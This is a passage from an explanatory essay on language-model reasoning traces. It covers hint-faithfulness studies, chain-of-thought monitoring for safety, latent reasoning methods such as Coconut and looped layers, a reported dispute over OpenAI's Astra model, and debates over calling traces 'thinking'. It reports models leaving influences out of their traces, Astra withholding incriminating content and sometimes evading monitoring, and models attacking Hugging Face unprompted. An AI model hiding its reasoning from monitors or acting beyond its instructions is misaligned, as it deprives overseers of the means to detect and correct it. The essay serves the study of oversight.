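A model can use a hint like "the answer is C" in a single forward pass, so it doesn't have to write anything about it. Anthropic acknowledges that the questions in its study weren't hard enough to require a trace, and suggests that a model may have to reveal its reasoning on harder tasks. Models in the study mentioned hints less often when the questions were harder. But a harder question doesn't make the hint any harder to use, so we can't infer from this finding whether models would reveal their reasoning on tasks that do require a trace.

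METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argued in 2025 that traces can stay informative despite such results, particularly when a model can't do the task without writing out its steps. Young cites this view and considers the new data consistent with it. The view also fits the theory of computation and the results on early settling, in which the traces for harder questions revealed the answer about as fast as R1 formed it. However, a model can need its trace even if the text doesn't mean what it appears to mean, as the small models trained on swapped maze traces showed.

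Korbak and colleagues (2025) called monitoring traces a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. People can read a trace for signs of bad reasoning or bad intentions, which they can't do with a network's internal numbers. The opportunity is fragile partly because outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't reward a model for keeping its trace readable or accurate. Penalising a model for what it writes in its trace can also make the trace less informative.

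An incomplete trace can still be useful for this purpose if it shows an obvious error or a plan to cheat. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore recommend using traces to identify answers that shouldn't be trusted, rather than to certify that an answer is right. A trace with no sign of a problem is much weaker evidence, since most traces in Anthropic's experiment didn't mention the hint.

### How far the comparison with shoppers goes

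Models and people both give plausible reasons that leave out something that influenced them, and both may do this most often when nobody would offer the influence as a reason. In Young's word search, only 2.4% of the responses that followed a professor's opinion left it out of both the trace and the answer. For hints given as a visual pattern, the figure was 38%, though there were only 186 such cases.

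But most hints are more obvious influences than the position of a pair of stockings. Shoppers had no reason to think position mattered, whereas the professor's opinion is stated in the prompt. Anthropic compares the model to a student who receives a note with the answer before an exam. If the student explained their answer without mentioning the note, we would suspect dishonesty, not poor introspection. If a model's training rewarded only the right answer, that could explain why it left out the hint, without assuming dishonesty or poor introspection.

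Another difference is that the shoppers explained a choice they had already made, while a trace comes before the answer and can help produce it.

Barez and colleagues defend holding models to a stricter standard than people, even though people also rationalise. They point out that we can often check what people say in important matters against documents and other evidence, while researchers often use traces without any such check. Training can also, deliberately or not, teach a model to keep its objectives out of its trace, whereas people aren't normally trained to separate what they think from what they say. Finally, researchers can inspect a model's internal numbers, but they have no right to inspect a person's thoughts.

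Researchers can also repeat an experiment on a model in ways that are impossible with people. A researcher who doubts that a hint changed a model's answer can remove the hint and ask again. To settle Newell and Shanks's objection to the stocking study in this way, the same shoppers would have had to forget the stockings and choose again with the pairs in a different order.

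## Inner speech and reasoning without words

Reading a reasoning trace to learn how a model reached its answer makes most sense if reasoning happens in sentences. Many people believe they think this way. Plato called thought a silent conversation of the soul with itself, and in the early twentieth century the psychologist John Watson argued that thinking was largely speech too faint to hear. On this view, a machine that reasons should do so in sentences too.

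Watson's version failed a test in 1947, when a volunteer named Scott Smith took enough curare to paralyse every muscle used in speech. He stayed conscious and afterwards described what had happened around him. But inner speech may not need any muscles, so the experiment left open the more common belief that we think in words only we can hear.

### Thought without an inner voice

For *The Phenomena of Inner Experience*, Heavey and Hurlburt (2008) gave 30 students beepers that went off at random times and asked what they had been experiencing just before each beep. Students reported inner speech in about a quarter of these moments, but individuals ranged from never reporting it to reporting it most of the time. In about a fifth of the moments, students reported a definite thought without words or images.

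These are introspective reports, but behavioural tests support them. In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (2024), Nedergaard and Lupyan compared 47 adults who reported a lot of inner speech with 46 who reported little. Those who reported little were worse at remembering words and at judging whether the names of two pictures rhymed. They were no worse at switching between tasks, although psychologists had thought people did this partly by talking to themselves.

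Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) make a broader case in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, based partly on brain imaging. Researchers first find the areas of a person's brain that respond to language, then give the person other tasks. These areas are mostly inactive during arithmetic, logic problems and reasoning about what other people believe.

Most of the remaining evidence comes from people who have lost language through brain damage. Varley and colleagues (2005) studied three men with severe aphasia, who could not reliably tell who had killed whom in a sentence like "The man killed the lion". The men could still subtract 13 from 59 and 59 from 13, although order matters in subtraction in much the same way.

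However, these men had learned arithmetic before they lost language. Their abilities show that an adult can reason without language, but not that anyone could have learned to reason this way without it. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought that children first talk themselves through problems aloud and later do so silently. The philosopher Andy Clark argues that words extend thought, because putting an idea into words lets a person hold on to it and examine it.

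Frank, Everett, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008) tested speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language without words for exact numbers. The speakers could match a row of objects exactly while they could see it, but made mistakes when they had to remember how many there were. Fedorenko and Gibson later co-wrote the 2024 article arguing that language is not the medium of thought. The 2008 result is compatible with that view, because number words can help someone keep track of a quantity even if the reasoning about it happens outside the brain's language areas.

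Written steps seem to help a language model in a similar way, by carrying results from one forward pass to the next. If that is all they do, the words may be unnecessary, because a model could carry its results forward in another form.

### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. They cited the research on language and the brain as a reason to let models reason without words, so their method also started from an idea about people, but the opposite one from the chain of thought. It is a form of latent reasoning, meaning extra computation in a network's internal numbers that the model doesn't write out. They called it Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought", and it works as follows:

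1. The model reads the question, followed by a marker that opens the wordless stretch.
2. The network runs once. Instead of choosing a token, it takes the last layer's internal state, a list of numbers, and uses this as its next input.
3. It repeats this a fixed number of times.
4. After a closing marker, the model goes back to choosing tokens and writes its answer.

An internal state can hold far more information than a word. The Coconut experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that picks each token from a list of about 50,000, so each choice conveys at most log₂ 50,000, or about 16 bits. The state that Coconut feeds back consists of 768 numbers.

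A model can't use such inputs at first, so the team trained it in stages. The first stage used complete written solutions. Each later stage replaced one more written step, starting from the beginning, with one or two fed-back states, until no written steps were left.

They tested the model on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K and on two sets of logic puzzles about invented categories. ProntoQA puzzles involve following a chain of rules such as "every A is a B". ProsQA puzzles contain many more branches that lead nowhere, so the model has to plan ahead. The last column of the table shows results for a model that went through the same staged training but received a meaningless filler token in place of each state.

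| Test | Immediate answer | Chain of thought | Coconut | Filler, same training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 16.5% | 42.9% | 34.1% | 24.1% |
| ProntoQA | 93.8% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| ProsQA | 76.7% | 77.5% | 97.0% | 96.6% |

Coconut scored lower than chain of thought on arithmetic but much higher on puzzles that need planning. It also used fewer forward passes, about 14 per ProsQA puzzle compared with 49 for chain of thought.

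Hao and colleagues explain the ProsQA result by saying a state can keep several options open, whereas a written step commits the model to one. When they switched the model back to words after one or two states, its probabilities were spread over several possible next steps. This resembles the search that Tree of Thoughts organised from outside the model.

But the filler did almost as well on ProsQA, and filler can't carry a state forward, so most of the gain there must have come from the staged training and the additional parallel computation. The GSM8K results are better evidence for the fed-back states, which beat filler by ten points, although reasoning in words beat both. Training with fed-back states is also slow, because the network has to compute each state before starting the next, whereas it can process all the tokens of a written solution at once.

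### Repeating the layers

Geiping and colleagues (2025) kept the words but added computation before each one, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. They also appealed to human thought, pointing out that a good deal of it happens in the brain before a person says the first word of an answer. Their model has two opening layers, four middle layers that it can repeat, and two closing layers. For the text so far, x, it computes

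e = P(x)

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

p = C(sᵣ)

P stands for the opening layers, R for the repeated ones and C for the closing ones, which give the probabilities p for the next token. The starting state s₀ is random, and every repetition also receives e, so information about the text stays available. With r repetitions, a token passes through 4r + 4 layers, which is 36 for 8 repetitions and 260 for 64, though the model stores only eight layers.

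The design is called recurrent depth or a looped transformer. The team trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters on ordinary text and varied the number of repetitions at random, so that users could later choose the number. According to Raschka, an AI researcher who reviewed work on looping in September 2026, the model's scores on HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday texts, levelled off after about eight repetitions. Arithmetic and programming benefited from more repetitions.

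Raschka also describes a study that separated memory from reasoning. Repeating layers hardly changed how much a model could memorise, but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics problems. The theory of computation would predict this, because repetition adds successive steps without adding parameters in which to store facts.

A looped model still has to choose a token after every pass and can write a chain of thought like any other model, whereas Coconut removes the words from the chain of thought. The table shows how many layers in a row each design can use before it has to choose a token, for a network with 100 layers.

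| Design | Layers in a row without a token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 100 |
| All layers run twice | 200 |
| All layers run 64 times | 6,400 |
| Coconut with 63 fed-back states | 6,400 |

### Traces that nobody had to read

A model that reasons in tokens may still write text that people can't follow. R1-Zero's traces mixed languages, mainly English and Chinese, which had made up most of its earlier training text. Fluent bilingual speakers also switch between languages, but R1-Zero was not writing for a listener, and it earned the same reward for the same answer whether its trace used one language or two.

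For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for consistency:

words in the target language / all words in the trace

A trace of 1,000 words with 200 in the wrong language would earn a reward of 0.8. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that adding this reward slightly reduced performance. In a test on a smaller model, mathematics scores stayed about the same and programming scores fell a little. This shows that readable text and correct answers are separate goals, but not that mixing languages is a better way to reason, since almost any additional requirement can interfere with training for the main one.

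Researchers have also noticed odd words in the traces of later models. Bronson Schoen reads such traces at Apollo Research, a safety organisation that has worked with OpenAI. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026), a Chinese article about an interview with Schoen, lists "craft", "vantage", "illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade" among the words that became much more frequent during training. Schoen estimated that they had roughly their English meaning about a third of the time, and that otherwise nobody could be sure what they meant. In one trace, "disclaimer illusions" appeared in the middle of a mathematics problem, and the reasoning then continued as before.

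"Craft" was easier to interpret because it often appeared just before the model moved from its trace to the answer for the user, as in "let's craft message to final". Schoen argues that nothing in training pushes the trace towards standard English, so shorthand develops, much as it does in notes people write for themselves.

That may be right for "craft", but some of the other words may not mean anything. Outcome-based training gives credit to every token in a successful attempt, so a useless habit can spread if it does no harm. Researchers could test this by deleting or replacing the words and checking whether the answers change. The article calls the vocabulary an "internal dialect", which assumes that the words have meanings to translate. The evidence is also second-hand, and readers outside these companies can rarely see the original traces.

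### The Astra report

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model but would make less of its "thinking" visible. In *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) says the technique was recurrent depth and the information came from an anonymous source who knew about Astra's development. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in internal numbers that people can't read.

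Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied the next day that he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor, "kicked off by confused reporting". He said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim points out that Pachocki didn't deny using recurrence. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses looping, but notes that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would fit the statement equally well.

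*Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026), an article in Fortune, reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping so that the model's reasoning would stay legible. That is close to a confirmation, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, does not mention the technique. Astra therefore probably uses recurrent depth, but the number of repetitions is unknown.

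Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research organisation Redwood Research, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Most of the concern was about later models. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, said he didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but he feared that OpenAI could now "massively increase the recurrence". Other safety researchers told Kahn that competitors would copy the technique and take it further.

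The table of layers supports both sides. Running a model's 100 layers twice gives it up to 200 successive layers between tokens, while a written trace of 1,000 tokens gives it up to 100,000 in total, so the model still has to write out the steps of a long problem. With 64 repetitions, it could do many shorter problems without writing anything, and going from 2 repetitions to 64 requires no new idea.

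### Why Astra's traces became less informative

OpenAI's safety overview says that people can learn less from Astra's reasoning traces than from those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its trace and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text.

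Looping may not be why traces were becoming a worse guide. Three days after the release, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gave other reasons. Models' reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people, other AIs and tools, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do much more without writing anything. Gizmodo reported that Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, also blamed more intelligent models rather than "architecture changes". In a 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak had named both latent reasoning and drift away from legible English as threats to readable traces.

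OpenAI's later research makes the separation from architecture less clear. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that "some architectural changes" improve what models can do without a trace. So does lower perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th of N tokens. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. The finding about architecture doesn't prove that looping made Astra's traces less informative, but it is a reason not to rule it out.

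The finding about perplexity matters more, because every developer tries to lower perplexity. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without a reasoning trace, and adds that looping can increase this ability further. If so, a company's models would come to need their traces less even if it never used latent reasoning, at least on problems of a given difficulty.

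Raschka is less worried about short traces. He argues that nobody considers GPT-5.6 Sol much harder to interpret than the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, even though Luna uses 80% more tokens to reach similar scores. His comparison is a fair reason not to treat length as a measure of openness, but it doesn't address OpenAI's own tests, which looked at what the traces contained.

### Efficiency and the readable record

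Kahn writes that looping needs less computing power for each prompt, which is only indirectly true. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs its 22 layers twice. It stores about half as many parameters in its layers as a 44-layer model would, which saves memory, but each pass takes about as much computation as in the 44-layer model. Its developers found that a third run improved the model only slightly, not enough to be worthwhile.

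The fairest comparison that Raschka describes, a September 2026 study called SMELT, matched looped and ordinary models for computation per token, total parameters and memory for earlier tokens. It estimated that looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well. That would save a lot of money for a company that spends billions of dollars on training, but it is modest compared with the gains from chains of thought.

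Larger savings would have to come from writing less, and the evidence on this is mixed. Raschka describes an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model that combined each new token with the last internal state from the previous pass, a compromise between Coconut and an ordinary transformer. The model wrote shorter traces on mathematics problems without losing accuracy, but the difference disappeared after the researchers trained it to follow instructions.

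Written reasoning, however, gives investigators a record they have already needed. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' traces was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened. The hint tests showed that traces often leave out what determined an answer, but even an incomplete trace is much easier to read than a model's internal numbers.

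Based on the published results, running the layers twice seems a reasonable trade if a company measures what its reasoning traces lose. Replacing the words altogether would give up far more, for gains that researchers have shown mainly on small models and artificial puzzles. Developers can also keep the words and use more computation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but needs more computation to do so.

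Training may help too. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for writing traces that helped a reader predict their output. This made all three models they tested easier to monitor. The models' traces had previously become less useful, in one case because developers had trained the model to compress them. The researchers had to reward informative traces directly, just as R1's developers had to reward the use of one language.

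## What human terms do to users and researchers

Safety researchers want reasoning traces to stay readable, but most people who use reasoning models never see one. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users a summary instead, while DeepSeek's R1 shows the whole trace. Products often label both summaries and full traces "thinking". Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) introduces reasoning models as ones that "show their working", but also reports how often the models' reasoning left out a hint they had used.

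OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models divide their output into three channels: one for the trace, one for the answer, and one for commentary that people can follow. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company knows how the models produce the commentary. Someone who reads a model's "thinking" may therefore be reading commentary on the trace rather than the trace itself. Companies also charge customers for tokens that are hidden from them.

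### Whether traces make people trust wrong answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how such text affects people's judgement. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, four of them right and four wrong. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve, but participants knew enough science to follow an explanation. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

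The researchers split the participants into five groups of 25, and each group saw different text beside the answer. Other models wrote the summaries and arguments after R1 had answered.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| R1's full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
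| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers, right or wrong, but the table doesn't support this for traces. People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers but no more wrong ones, and people who saw a summary accepted slightly fewer wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four judgements in a hundred, which could easily be due to chance.

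The researchers define false trust as

wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

By this measure, false trust was highest (47.3%) among people who saw only the answer. It was 41.9% with a trace and 40.9% with arguments on both sides. These figures are high partly because half of the answers were wrong. If R1 had been right nine times out of ten, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, the share of accepted answers that were wrong would have been 9.1% for people who saw only the answer and 7.4% for those who saw a trace.

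After each problem, participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. More worryingly, they said yes for 56.5% of the traces and 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, although a different model had written those arguments without any record of how R1 worked. Like the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings, these participants seem to have judged how plausible an account was.

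When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers but were right about only 55.8% of them. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and were right about 66.7%. Finding a trace helpful was therefore a poor sign that the answer was right. This doesn't show that convincing traces misled people, since they may call a trace helpful because they already believe the answer.

The evidence of harm is better for explanations in general. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and others, in which explanations made people rely more on answers to general-knowledge questions, whether the answers were right or wrong. In *ReTrace* (2025), a study of ways to display traces, some participants instead became more doubtful when the trace showed hesitation and repeated self-checking. Most of the others felt more confident when they understood the trace better. The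 questions were easy, and people who read the raw trace judged 17 of 18 answers correctly.

These studies changed the text people saw but not its label, so they can't show how the word "thinking" affects people. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same trace, labelled "thinking" for one and "intermediate text" for the other.

### Traces that help a model but not a reader

The best traces for training a model may not be the easiest for people to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, fine-tuned four small models on questions about which events in a passage happened at the same time. They used R1's traces, summaries of those traces, explanations that another model wrote afterwards, and correct traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts. R1's traces produced the most accurate model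 in three of the four cases, while the program's correct traces were among the least useful.

The researchers then asked 100 people to rate the traces, 25 people for each kind. On a five-point scale for how easy each step was to follow, R1's traces scored 3.46 and the program's scored 4.84. People also found R1's traces much more mentally demanding, rating them 4.65 compared with 2.31 for the program's.

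Bhambri and colleagues recommend using traces only to improve a model and producing separate explanations for users. That seems reasonable, but their experiment doesn't show that a trace helps because it is hard to read. R1's traces were wordy, while the prompt for the summaries set a limit of under 100 words. Length could explain both results, since a longer trace allows the model more computation but takes more work to read. A separate explanation may also be easier to follow but still misreport how the model reached its answer, as the one-sided arguments in the exam study could.

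### Human terms in research papers

Researchers use human terms too, and more often than they used to. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured this with AnthroScore, a method that Cheng and others introduced in 2024. It hides the name of the system in a sentence and has an older language model, RoBERTa, estimate which pronoun would fit the gap. The score is

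A = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)]

In the sentence "The model understands the question", the words "the model" are hidden. If "he" and "she" together have a 0.6 probability of filling the gap and "it" has 0.3, the score is positive and the sentence counts as anthropomorphic, meaning it describes the system in human terms. An abstract counts as anthropomorphic if it has at least one such sentence.

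Ibrahim and Cheng applied this to 158,847 abstracts of computer-science preprints. The share that counted rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among abstracts about language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In 41,836 older abstracts from research on language technology, the share rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. It was highest in work on interpreting models, on ethics and on dialogue systems.

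The exact percentages for the preprints are uncertain because the paper's graph of the same trend runs only from 12% to 30%. The method also counts abstracts rather than sentences, so researchers could produce a rise as large as the one in the preprints just by writing one more sentence about their models in each abstract. If each such sentence had a 10% chance of counting, an abstract with four would count 34% of the time, and one with five would count 41% of the time. The method measures how researchers write, which may differ from what they believe.

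AI researchers have long borrowed from the study of the mind. *The Import and Export of Cognitive Science* (2009) counted 442 citations to the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1988, 111 of them from AI journals, more than from any other field. To see how researchers use psychology now, *The Incomplete Bridge* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 25,843 papers from seven leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 3,962 mentioned language models in the title or abstract, and 1,006 of those, about a quarter, cited at least one psychology paper.

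Jiang and colleagues warn that researchers often return to a few well-known theories for their familiarity rather than their fit, and that words change meaning between fields. For example, "attention" means something different in psychology than in a transformer, and a model that produces varied output isn't necessarily creative in the human sense.

The two counts cover different papers, so they can't show how many authors use human terms without reading any psychology. A paper can cite psychology and still use it carelessly, as the STaR paper did when it cited Ericsson and Simon.

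### Assumptions that may have narrowed research

Ibrahim and Cheng are more concerned about the assumptions behind the words. They identify five, and suggest alternatives to each:

| Area | Assumption | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Human-like methods work best | Reading text as bytes instead of word pieces, or reasoning in internal numbers |
| Making models safe and helpful | Models should reason about human values | Precise rules for each role, or methods from control engineering |
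| Testing | Tests made for people measure what models can do | Tests based on models' own weaknesses |
| Explaining behaviour | Human-like behaviour has human-like motives | Treating the behaviour as role-play |
| Everyday use | Using a model is like talking to a person | Structured forms and suggested inputs |

The example about testing is the most convincing. Ibrahim and Cheng cite research by McCoy and others, who found that models, including OpenAI's o1, have weaknesses related to how common a task or an answer is in their training text. Exams written for people aren't designed to find these weaknesses. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, also warn that tests designed for people can make an AI system look more or less capable than it is. They suggest using the methods of comparative cognition, the branch of psychology that studies how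 different animals think.

Ibrahim and Cheng's examples about training are weaker. Word pieces make models sensitive to spelling mistakes and represent some languages less efficiently than others, but developers also have a practical reason to use them, because the same text is several times longer when represented as bytes. As an alternative to chain of thought, Ibrahim and Cheng suggest Coconut, which was itself partly based on a different idea about people and did worse than written steps on arithmetic.

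Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to notice when a human comparison has become the default, but not to stop using ideas about people. They credit such ideas with helping to produce chain-of-thought prompting and instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests.

### The case against "thinking"

Kambhampati and colleagues go further. In their position paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, they ask researchers to stop describing traces as reasoning or thinking. They make four claims about the practice:

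1. It is wishful, as McDermott complained of program names in 1976.
2. It has little concrete evidence to support it.
3. It gives people false confidence in models' answers.
4. It may lead researchers into fruitless projects.

They mainly ask whether a trace leads to the answer in a way that a reader could follow logically, rather than whether models reason like people. This is close to Quanta Magazine's definition of reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow from each other. They exclude messages that a model sends to other programs, such as search queries, because the receiving program has to be able to interpret them. They claim only that a trace doesn't have to make sense to a reader, and that when it does, the model may just be imitating the human text it learned from.

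The record supports the first claim fairly well. Wei and colleagues' untested comparison with human thought is an example of wishful description, and so is DeepSeek's "aha moment".

The second claim is too broad. Kambhampati and colleagues say that no theory causally links the meaning of a trace to the answer, but the theory of computation does for problems like the cups one, where later steps need correct earlier results. A narrower claim, that a trace doesn't have to make sense to a person, fits both that theory and their mixed results on mazes.

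They rely on the exam study for the third claim, reporting that users who saw traces or summaries became more likely to accept wrong answers than users who saw only the answer. The study's figures show no such increase. The claim may still be true of other people or tasks, but this experiment isn't evidence for it.

The best example of the fourth claim is trace length. Some of the growth in traces came from how training divided the reward, but researchers took it as a sign that models were learning to think. Kambhampati and colleagues also criticise the work of Gandhi and colleagues on checking and backtracking, but that research was not fruitless. Teaching a small model those habits made its later training much more effective. This worked even when the example solutions were wrong, as the critics would expect.

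### Traces as additions to the prompt

Kambhampati and colleagues also develop the speculative idea, raised with the maze experiments, that a trace acts as an addition to the prompt. For a task T and a model M, there may be some extra text A that makes success more likely:

P(M(T + A) solves T) > P(M(T) solves T)

Training would then teach the model to write a suitable A for each task before it answers. They cite jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, as evidence that A doesn't have to make sense to a person, because some jailbreaks work by adding strings of characters that look meaningless.

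The proposal is useful because it doesn't assume that a trace is a record of thought. But the inequality is also true of a correct worked solution, which is extra text that makes success more likely. It expresses only the fact that traces help. To explain why they help, it would need to predict which additions help. If a good addition works only by making a problem more like those in the training data, researchers should be able to find meaningless additions that work as well as a model's own traces on long problems. The theory of computation predicts that meaningless additions won't work as well unless they carry intermediate results in some form.

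### Defences of human terms

People often defend human terms as a convenient shorthand. *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers*, a 2026 post by Jessica on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, traces this defence to the computer scientist John McCarthy. In 1983 he argued that such terms are worth using when they express something that would be less convenient to say another way. If someone says that a dog wants to go out, we know roughly what it will do without deciding whether the dog knows what it wants. In the same way, a programmer who hears that "the model thinks the file is in another folder" knows what to correct, but wouldn't know from a list of the network's internal numbers.

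The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to understand a machine: through its physical parts, through the purpose it was designed for, and by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Another philosopher, Keith Frankish, thinks the third is the only interesting way to interact with a language model.

Jessica accepts some of this but thinks McCarthy's defence suited simpler programs, which few people would mistake for a person. We are bad at noticing when we have stopped speaking "as if" and started believing what we say. Someone who is suicidal, for example, may be worse off if they assume a model understands their situation because it writes as though it does. The post suggests terms such as "so-called reasoning", which keep the familiar word but signal doubt.

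McCarthy's defence also lets us judge individual terms by whether they help people predict what a system will do. "Backtracking" helps when a model playing Countdown drops one combination of numbers and tries another, because it describes something we can see in the text. "Realising a mistake" is riskier because it describes an internal process that the text may not reflect, and models often write "wait" when nothing is wrong.

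A second defence of human terms is that ideas from psychology have produced useful methods, such as chain-of-thought prompting, and accurate predictions. Liu, Geng and colleagues correctly predicted that chain-of-thought prompting would harm most models' performance on three tasks. Those predictions required detailed knowledge of the relevant psychology, so they support careful use of psychology more than everyday use of human terms. Neither example shows that "thinking" is the right name for what a model does.

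Others defend traces because they help people find mistakes. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a trace can help in assessing a model's output even though it does not fully explain how the model produced it. The exam study partly supports this view. Among participants who said they could not solve a problem, those who saw the trace judged 58.9% of answers correctly, compared with 46.7% of those who saw only the answer.

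### What the critics recommend

Kambhampati and colleagues recommend that researchers stop looking for meaning in traces on users' behalf. They say people should decide whether to trust an answer by checking the answer itself, not by how readable its trace is. They also want developers to stop making traces look more human, and to be free to train them purely for accuracy even if the traces stop looking like language.

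The advice to check the answer is sound when someone can do so, as with a program that has tests or a proof that a computer can verify. Most everyday questions have no such check, so a visible mistake in the trace may be the best warning a user gets.

The evidence can't settle whether to train traces purely for accuracy, because that depends on priorities. Kambhampati and colleagues expect readable meaning to fade as developers use more outcome-based training, and conclude that people shouldn't depend on it. Korbak and colleagues also think it could fade, but conclude that developers should try to preserve it. They disagree about whether a readable but incomplete record is worth losing some accuracy or using more computation. Keeping R1's trace in one language reportedly reduced its performance only slightly.

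Developers could follow the last recommendation and still keep traces readable, because a trace can be in plain English without "hmm" or "aha". DeepSeek did the opposite when it trained R1 on conversational examples.
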